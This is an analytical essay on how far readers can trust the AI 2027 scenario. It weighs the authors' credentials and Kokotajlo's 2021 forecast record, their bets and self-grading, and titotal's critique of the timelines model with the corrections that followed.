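Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI as a governance researcher and did not build models. The job presumably taught him how such a company makes decisions and what its staff expect. He may have learned less secret information there than readers imagine, since he wrote in a later note on his essay that public information accounted for most of the change in his forecast dates.

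Alexander hints that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo because of the essay. If so, a reader who counts both the job and the essay as evidence is partly counting the essay twice. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, when few of his predictions could be checked, so the company can't have based its decision on how accurate they turned out to be.

Lifland has the most direct evidence of forecasting skill. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page from the launch lists him first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the current page lists him second. A leaderboard covers many questions, so luck matters less than it does for a single essay. But it includes only questions that already have answers, and it is weak evidence about whether he is right to allow for an Automated Coder as late as 2070.

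Alexander also counted an early investment in Anthropic by Jonas Vollmer's fund as a practical kind of forecasting. It was clearly a good investment. But venture investors expect most of their bets to fail, so a reader would need to see the fund's other bets before inferring much about Vollmer's judgement.

Several members of the team have done research. Lifland co-created TextAttack, a tool for generating inputs that cause language models to make mistakes. Thomas Larsen worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree at Harvard focused on hardware. They can follow technical work that most of their readers can't, but predicting it is a different skill. Alexander helped with writing and publicity, and said he could take no credit for the forecast itself.

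The launch page also thanks about 80 people by name for comments on drafts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The list includes skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Steve Newman, so it is not a list of supporters. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines supplement, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. A reader who trusts everyone with credentials on the project therefore still has to choose between very different dates.

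### Dai and Huang's objection

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai, Saffron Huang criticized the authors for making "a big deal of their credentials". Huang studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, one of the companies whose future the scenario concerns. She thought the emphasis on credentials gave people, especially those new to the subject, the illusion that the events were basically inevitable. People who believe that may not try to change what happens.

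The website's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the authors' "experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. Huang noted that the authors used a footnote to say they hoped the scenario would not come true.

Huang also disliked what she called mixed signals. The charts and credentials lead readers to take a particular line on a graph seriously, but when somebody questions the line, the authors can reply that their uncertainty is very wide. By then, she argued, they have already fixed the line in the reader's mind.

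A forecaster's skill doesn't make the predicted event inevitable. A doctor's qualifications make her warning about smoking more believable, but the patient can still quit. Huang is right, though, that a single story with dates hides where people could have acted differently. She had little evidence that the story discouraged readers, mainly a friend in AI safety who found it depressing. Vance, at least, read it and still expected slow economic change.

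Kokotajlo told Huang that he doubted the scenario would be influential enough to fulfil itself, and said that policy recommendations would follow. Huang wondered why the group hadn't waited and published everything together. Its recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026, 15 months after the scenario.

The authors' credentials support some parts of the scenario much better than others. Lifland's forecasting scores may be a reason to listen to him about coding, but they are no reason to expect that a committee's 6–4 or 4–6 vote will decide humanity's fate. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo acknowledged that the team had asked people in Washington about the 2028 election, found that nobody knew, and gone with the best guess. The website presents that guess in the same confident tone as everything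 else.

Sun doubted many of the predictions but admired the authors for putting dates on them, because critics would mock them for any mistakes. Dai was less impressed, because she expected that if an event predicted for November 2025 didn't happen, the authors would say the general trend still fit their story. She also pointed out that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right and can later argue that those were the ones that mattered. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the obvious place to test this.

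### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo began *What 2026 looks like* at a workshop on writing stories about the future, and told Sun he then worked on it half-time for perhaps two months. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. He warned readers that he fully expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

| What Kokotajlo described | His date | What happened |
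|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that people enjoy and will pay for | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| Revenue that covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI reached a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| A chip battle between the US and China, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| New factories easing the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
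| AI as good as human experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation | 2025 | An AI called Cicero did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Companies making AI work longer before it answers, rather than making it bigger | 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI propaganda dividing the internet into separate political territories | 2024–2026 | Little sign of it |
| AI assistants that do useful work | 2026 | Right |

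The prediction that AI would work for longer at a time is probably the most impressive. In 2021 the best-known language models mostly continued the text they were given. Kokotajlo reasoned that developers would next train them to write notes to themselves, and then combine several models that check one another's work. He said in an interview for *Asterisk* magazine (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

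He was sometimes right for the wrong reason. He expected useful agents by 2025 because he thought companies would train language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies did build agents, but they trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. His success is therefore slightly weaker evidence for his next forecast, which also depends on how one kind of AI leads to another.

The mistakes about society were larger. Kokotajlo imagined a Christian Coalition with its own email client, social network and payment system. His section on 2024 mentions "Harris' election", although Harris lost. He told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda. He then gave a small example of what Dai was worried about, adding that he might have been right after all because propaganda's effects were so hard to measure.

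In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader scored the forecast's predictions for 2022 to 2024. He marked 19 of the 35 predictions right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (His printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) He marked 7 of the 9 predictions for 2022 right, but only 7 of the 16 for 2024. He thought the technical predictions generally did better than those about society.

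He spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after hearing from Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's colleague. He gave "the hype is building" the same weight as an estimate of the computing power behind the largest AI model. Other people could easily have marked the essay differently. He counted the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive, but Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that it had failed, and Kokotajlo agreed.

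It is also hard to say what an ordinary score would be. A rough comparison is the annual State of AI Report, whose writers make about ten predictions for the coming year and later grade themselves. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true and 13 partly did. With half a point for each partial success, they scored 57%, compared with 67% for Kokotajlo on the same scale. He was also predicting up to three years ahead rather than one. But the report's writers set out to make testable claims, while Kokotajlo's grader had to pick claims out of a story.

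Kokotajlo ended the published essay just before the most controversial part of the story. He later explained that his median at the time was around 2029 and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI decades later had found the essay plausible without realising what it was leading to. The essay's good reputation is therefore based on the chapters that he and the sceptics disagreed about least.

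### How much one success should count

Suppose 50 people publish scenarios about AI, and five of them are skilled forecasters. A skilled author has a 50% chance of a striking success, and an unskilled one has a 10% chance. On average, the five skilled authors produce 2.5 successes and the other 45 produce 4.5. If a reader knows only that an author has had a striking success, the chance that the author is skilled is 2.5 out of 7, or about 36%. This is well above the 10% chance for an author picked at random, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

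A second success makes an author much more likely to be skilled. If everyone writes another scenario with the same chances as before, on average 1.25 skilled authors and 0.45 unskilled ones will succeed both times, so an author with two successes is about 74% likely to be skilled. An author who succeeds once and then fails is about 24% likely to be skilled, which is still more likely than a newcomer.

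The 74% figure holds only if an unskilled author needs separate luck for each success. But an author who always expects fast progress may succeed twice because progress stays fast. If unskilled authors who succeeded once have a 30% chance of doing so again, 1.35 of them will succeed both times, and the probability of skill after two successes falls to 48%. Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios rely on AI continuing to improve quickly, so even if *AI 2027* proved very accurate, that success would not be fully independent of the first.

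Dai's point about making many predictions applies here too. If an unskilled author publishes dozens of claims and admirers pick out the best ones afterwards, the chance of an apparent success might be 25% rather than 10%. The unskilled authors would then produce 11.25 successes, and an author with a single success would have only an 18% chance of being skilled.

Nobody knows exactly how likely Daniel Kokotajlo was to get the predictions in his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" right by luck. The technical half would probably have been hard to guess, since most forecasters in the following years expected much slower progress than occurred. The half about society seems much less impressive. Readers should therefore trust him more on what the next AI systems will be able to do than on how presidents and voters will respond.

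Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate essay but were busy with their jobs at AI companies and research groups. If he is right, his success shows that he belongs to a well-informed group, not that he is the best forecaster in it, and most readers never hear the dates the others predict.

When Collier asked how much the essay should increase her trust in him, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He noted that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the essay but more technological change, including AI that keeps learning after training and AI that speeds up its own development. That seems a fair explanation of why success with the essay might not carry over to *AI 2027*.

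### Bets

Readers can also ask what an author would lose by being wrong. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. It also offered to bet with people who disagreed.

The team's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* announced two bets. In one, Diego Basch will pay $100 if AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and will receive $100 if it does not. Betting against him at even odds makes sense only for someone who thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone by then. Kokotajlo thought so, but Lifland's median for it was 2030, so the bet did not reflect a view the whole team shared.

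Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than the 2021 essay by April 2028. He pays $800 if he is wrong and gets $100 if he is right, so the team breaks even if it has a one-in-nine chance of winning. One team member complained in the announcement that this was still "basically giving money away". Taken literally, that means someone who worked on *AI 2027* gave it less than an 11% chance of being as accurate as the essay its lead author was known for.

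One possible judge of that bet is Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already called the 2021 essay "remarkably accurate" on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Having liked the essay, he might expect more of its successor, which would help Kulveit.

Losing a few hundred dollars matters little to people whose reputations are at stake anyway. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a more revealing bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. Odds like these give a number to readers who find "very likely" too vague.

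Most of the bets people offered the AI Futures Project depended on whether AI would rapidly speed up its own development in 2027 or 2028. The group asked for other kinds of bets, saying that repeating the same one would get boring. Winning ten bets on the same event would also show little more about a forecaster than winning one.

### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

The authors have graded *AI 2027* twice. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measures they could quantify were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the group put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and calculated that at 75% an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

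Some of the predictions in AI 2027 are easy to check. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while its authors judged the real lead to be two months at most.

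The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February were about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which produced a lower figure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by a sympathetic outsider in the autumn of 2025, gave a higher estimate, putting events about one month behind after six months, or at about 83% of the predicted pace.

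Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose a flattering comparison. When the AI 2027 team graded its forecast of AI's time horizon on coding tasks, it found that progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of its April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. The team reported both figures, but authors less concerned with honesty could have reported only the first.

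Predictions of how much AI speeds up AI research are harder to grade, because the authors have to estimate both the predicted speedup and the actual one. By February they had concluded that their original figure for early 2025 was too high. Their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as that original figure, so the scenario looked far behind schedule even though they thought AI had become more useful. METR's October assessment of Anthropic then put AI's contribution several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders could not have checked either result.

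Dai's prediction about excuses came partly true. In August the authors said their biggest error was on public concern about AI, which had grown much less than they expected in the poll they chose. They then wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right about the poll, but they had defended it in 2025. They still counted the prediction as a miss, and also admitted that China had not "woken up" on schedule.

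Progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* does not clearly count as a failure or a success. Replying to a sceptic's *My AI predictions for 2027*, Lifland said that *AI 2027* was roughly his 80th-percentile case for fast progress, and that he agreed with most of the sceptic's forecasts in his median case. He therefore expected events to fall behind the scenario. A wide range of paces slower than the scenario's would not have counted heavily against the authors, though a pace of 20% would have.

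### Revising often

The authors also revise their forecasts often. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier three times. Admirers may see these revisions as honest responses to evidence, while critics may see them as a sign that the authors don't know when AGI is coming and keep changing their story.

A forecaster with a good method may revise often, but shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way the next revision will go. If Kokotajlo expects that next month's evidence will move his date a year earlier, he should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that he was reacting too slowly to evidence. Three in a row is weak evidence of this, because three revisions in random directions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

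Dai, drawing on computer science, noted that a forecaster who wants to look right on average can cancel an old mistake by making a new one in the opposite direction. For example, a forecaster whose last date was too late could next give one that is too early. To catch this, readers need the old forecasts as well as the latest one. The AI Futures Project publishes charts of its past dates.

The size of the November 2026 revision is more worrying than how often the group revises. METR's assessment implied a speed-up that was very unlikely even under the group's most aggressive August forecast. This could be chance, but such a large surprise so soon suggests that the August range was too narrow. Readers can see the problem only because the group had published a forecast three months earlier, and the same mistake could have gone unnoticed in the work of a forecaster who published every few years.

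## Careful methodology as a reason for trust

Readers who knew nothing about who wrote *AI 2027* could still see that a lot of work had gone into it. The timelines supplement, for instance, comes with code that anyone can run. *AI 2027*'s description for search engines is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast." According to Lifland, Scott Alexander and others sometimes pointed to the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously.

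People who call a forecast careful may mean that it is long and detailed, that it uses mathematics, that its authors have published their code and assumptions, or that its method has been accurate before. Only past accuracy is direct evidence that a method works. Length mostly shows effort. Correct mathematics ensures that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions can still be wrong. Publishing the code and assumptions makes it easier for other people to find mistakes, but this improves the forecast only if somebody checks and the authors correct the mistakes.

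### How detail and mathematics persuade

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it always makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that specific ones give people something to disagree with. He also thought that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it.

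Even professionals can mistake that feeling for likelihood. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability cannot be higher, because relations are suspended in every case where both things happen. But the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both.

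Each group of forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Most people also see only one version of a scenario. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which helped them picture how it might happen. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the leading model similarly gives a reason for the arms race. A reader who finds the race more believable because of the theft should remember that the race could happen without it.

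Mathematics can impress people who cannot follow it. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the research described in two abstracts. He had added a sentence to one abstract, picked at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense there. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, while those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

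The mathematics behind *AI 2027* was not meaningless, so Eriksson's result does not count against the forecast. The result does suggest that a minister with a history degree should not treat being impressed by the mathematics as evidence that the forecast is sound.

### The April 2025 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast, on 5% of its computing power.

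The time-horizon method extends a trend that METR had published. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The forecasters had to estimate how long a task a superhuman coder would need to manage. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland's estimate was so high partly because he thought METR's test tasks were easier than real work of the same length.

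The forecasters also had to decide how fast the time horizon would grow. It had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the recent figure was based on few data points. Scores on another coding test suggested even faster growth. The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

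The last big choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The simulation then sped up progress to account for AI's growing help with AI research. The forecasters ran it many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and both got a median of 2027.

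The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it. Then they listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace.

| What the AI would still need | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
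| Doing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

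The simulation again shortened these times to allow for AI's help. Jurkovic's median was 2027, Lifland's was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland gave this method more weight because it estimates the gaps one by one instead of adjusting the required time horizon to cover them all.

### Endless doublings in 45 months

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last implies that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Call the total time T. The doublings after the first form the same series with every term cut by 10%, so they add up to 0.9T. Therefore T = 4.5 + 0.9T, which makes T 45 months. On this curve, an AI that started with a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 would have an infinite one by about December 2028, even before the simulation allowed for AI's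 help with research.

If each doubling takes less time than the last, inputs that sound very important hardly affect the forecast. Lifland's requirement of ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so it was about 16 doublings away, while Jurkovic's was about 10. If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would meet their requirements after about 73 and 45 months, more than two years apart. With shrinking doublings, it would meet them after about 37 and 29 months, eight months apart.

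The starting point matters just as little. Suppose AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second. Reaching Lifland's requirement would then take 36 additional doublings. These would add more than 13 years if every doubling took 4.5 months, but about eight months if each doubling took less time than the last.

The answer depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one is. AI would meet Lifland's requirement in about 51 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and in about 28 months if each took 15% less. The April model used 10% whenever it used this curve, but no measurement had shown that 10% was right.

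### What Johnson and titotal found

Within weeks of publication, Peter Johnson found that the results barely changed with how capable AI was at the start, although the method supposedly measured how far it still had to go. He thought the assumptions that each doubling would take less time than the last and that AI would speed up research largely determined the results, and that the authors should have said so at the front of the write-up instead of leaving it in a table. He also suspected them of counting the same evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, that might explain the recent acceleration in METR's data, and the acceleration could not then also support a separate assumption that doublings get easier.

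Lifland at first defended the model, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting time horizon was very low. In May 2025 he revised both methods and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the other method. The largest change better accounted for discoveries getting harder as research goes on.

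In June, titotal (2025) published the most thorough critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. A computational physicist who disclaimed any expertise in AI, titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail. After a video about the scenario drew millions of views, titotal read the code, which was only about 300 lines long.

Much of the critique concerns the shrinking doublings. Asked for AI's time horizon in 2030, the equation gives a negative number with an imaginary part, because by then the curve has already passed infinity. An equation can break down like this and still be useful over a shorter period, as titotal accepted, but there ought to be good reasons for choosing it. The write-up had four:

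- Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. In fact this would make progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve.
- METR's data showed a recent acceleration. But the data had only 11 points, and METR itself had warned that the acceleration might be a one-time gain.
- People who can do a one-month project need few extra skills for a two-month one. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long tasks.
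- An AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon. The authors themselves had not been sure of this.

Even if all four arguments were sound, they would support only a curve that gets steeper, and infinitely many curves do. titotal fitted two such curves to METR's data, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to never.

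titotal also found differences between the write-up and the code. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which had AI matching the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code did not use this curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He said that the curve had informed his estimate. titotal initially accused the authors of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table, withdrew the charge and apologised.

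The most important discovery came from running the simulation's formula for AI's effect on research speed back to 2022. The simulation assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that this figure would keep rising. For 2022, the formula gave about 0.6, which would mean early AI tools had slowed research by 40%.

The critique's most embarrassing charge concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed past time horizons and a steep curve into the future. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The model had not produced the curve. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. But when new AI models came out, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of the graph with the new results added and presented them as some support for the forecast. Anyone who saw those results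 fall on the curve would have thought the model had passed a test.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz called the critique excellent but thought it judged the model by the standards of physics. He argued that most claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny. The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that predictions of AI doom need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the critique was itself peer review.

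Mowshowitz has a point, because few journal referees would have gone through the code so closely. But titotal reviewed it because the scenario had gone viral, and the review came eleven weeks after publication, when nearly a million people had already visited the website. A model with the same mistakes and a few hundred readers would probably never have received such a review, even if its code had been public.

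### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland and his colleagues replied briefly in June, then in full in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that the graph should have come from the model. They had also found another bug that made the graph's curve too steep in 2025. They agreed that the argument about earlier releases was wrong, that they had combined parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps method badly, and that they should have checked how the model behaved when run backwards.

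Running the simulation backwards exposed a bug. Lifland assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Between those points, he meant the *extra* speed to grow by a constant proportion, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the extra speed would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, so research would go 1.87 times as fast. The code instead applied the rule to the total speeds and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. AI was therefore speeding up research far too much in the middle of the simulation, and fixing this alone made the median forecast nine months later.

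The authors paid two critics, titotal and Johnson, $500 each. The critics' corrections, along with a few of the authors' own smaller fixes, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. With the bug fixed, the version in which each doubling takes less time than the last matched past time horizons much better. The authors admitted that this was partly luck, because they had not checked the match before publishing.

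The forecasters still thought that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take less time than the last, and now considered the 45% probability they had given this too low. Their main argument, which METR had also made, was that if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite by definition, and steady doubling can never reach infinity. The forecasters also argued that long projects depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long project to another better than specialist knowledge does.

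A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI's time horizon doesn't have to become infinite for the AI to be superhuman. The physicist reasoned that a programmer might do ten years' worth of uninterrupted coding in a career, so an AI that can do ten-year tasks is already superhuman. One of the authors replied that steady doubling with a lower requirement was a reasonable view, and that readers could set the group's newer model to use it. The physicist did not concede that it was reasonable to assume each doubling would take less time than the last, and still thought an infinite time horizon made no sense.

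Lifland tried to check the 10% rate against his own experience of coding. He estimated how much harder some increases in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling was 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He did not think this was strong evidence, but there was little other evidence to use.

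The authors also responded to the test with billionths of a second. They said that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings are supposed to get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't answer Johnson's complaint that the write-up had given so little prominence to an assumption that affected the forecast so much.

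The critique ended with advice not to base decisions on such models, and to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid assuming something about timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays now and benefits over a whole career, so ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the early dates that company leaders predict, and the two would justify very different plans. The authors also thought "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

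That is a good defence of publishing a flawed model, especially since the authors offered money for corrections, but a weaker defence of how they presented it. It took them until December 2025, eight months after publication, to add a prominent warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement.

### The December 2025 replacement

At the end of that month, the AI Futures Project released a new model, which forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old time-horizon method had. With Lifland's middle estimates for every input, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old method had given January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time.

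The new model still extended METR's trend and assumed that doublings get easier. About two of the five years came from expecting AI to help less with research before it fully automates coding. Another year came from slower growth in companies' computing power and staff, one from including the computing power that experiments need, and one from updated estimates of other inputs. Most of the change therefore came from building a better model, and much less from events in 2025. A careful reader in April 2025 could not have known that a better model was possible and would give such a different answer. However, Lifland's 80% range had run to 2039, so December 2031 was well inside it.

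Readers drew opposite lessons from the revision. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that such a drastic slowdown made him lose some trust in the authors' forecasting. A physician said that good medical risk models also change their conclusions when their structure improves, even without new data. Both reactions make some sense. The revision was a reason to trust the old model less, but less honest forecasters could have kept it to themselves. Readers who punish every correction will discourage forecasters from publishing them.

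In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that even the new model's use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs and people strongly disagree about the shape of the curve. They added a method based on revenue and another, which they prefer, based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies.

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This is much easier to follow than the April 2025 model, but it depends on a guess about how much AI speeds up programmers now. Kokotajlo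 thought the current figure could be as low as 1.04, while Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives about 44 months starting from 1.04 and about 13 starting from 4.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave nearly the same date, because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. But the authors conceded in a note that they might have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

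By November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group again expected the decisive steps in 2027. The flawed model of April 2025 looks closer to its authors' current view than the improved model of December 2025 does. This doesn't mean that titotal was wrong about the bug, because a model with a serious mistake can still give a good date if the mistake happens to offset something its authors failed to foresee. But readers who took the critique as a reason to expect AI much later went further than titotal, who refused to offer any date.

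### What a non-specialist could have noticed

Hardly any politician or journalist would have found the bug in the code, but Lifland and Jurkovic published enough for a patient reader with a calculator to notice several of the other problems.

In the summary table, Jurkovic got 2027 and FutureSearch got 2032 using the same benchmarks-and-gaps method. The method alone evidently did not determine the date, so a reader who wanted to know why the story was set in 2027 would have to ask about the people who chose the inputs.

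Another clue was that the time-horizon method gave 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic, even though Lifland required a time horizon 80 times as long. When a large change to an important input barely affects the answer, something else must be determining it. A reader could have identified it by finding the 10% figure in the same table and adding up the doublings.

The explanations also made the guesswork plain. To estimate how long AI would need to learn to work without tests or clear instructions, Lifland combined several rough guesses, asked the AI model o3-mini what range they implied, and got 0.8 to 45 months. He wrote that this "seems roughly right so I'll go with that." Anyone who read that passage could tell that the result was not a measurement. But most people who heard that the forecast had a detailed appendix never opened it, so its existence reassured them even though they didn't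 know what it said.

A reader who did open the appendix could reasonably have concluded that the authors had thought hard about the question and that a superhuman coder by 2027 was possible. But the appendix gave much less reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, and the story's dates had not come from this model anyway.

A non-specialist could not judge other questions, such as whether the list of gaps was complete, or whether very large bodies of code would delay AI by 3 months or by 11. For these questions, the best substitute for checking was to read the strongest critique and the authors' reply, and see what each side conceded. By the end of June 2025, a reader could have done this in an evening and learned that the authors accepted several errors, that their critic had withdrawn one accusation, and that the two sides still disagreed about the shape of the curve.

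### Biological anchors

Before *AI 2027*, the most influential quantitative timeline forecast was probably Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that wanted to know how urgent AI risk was. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

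Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using biology as a guide. She took the human brain to perform something like 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 32, so the brain has performed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations by then, which was her lowest anchor. Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>. She put most of her weight on estimates in between, for training an artificial network of about the brain's size.

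She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast researchers would learn to do more with the same amount of computing, and how much companies would be willing to spend. From these she calculated the probability for each year that somebody could afford the necessary training. The median was around 2050.

Other people built on her work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on it in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson and Epoch AI each set the computing requirements in a later model the same way she did.

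Cotra's report was long and mathematical, and its spreadsheet and code let readers try their own assumptions. But its dates soon looked late. By 2022 her own median had moved to 2040. Astral Codex Ten later judged that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", although in spring 2026 LEAP's expert panel still gave similar dates for AGI. Computing power and research methods had both improved faster than expected. Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The method of comparing AI with the brain may have been sounder than the numbers that went into it.

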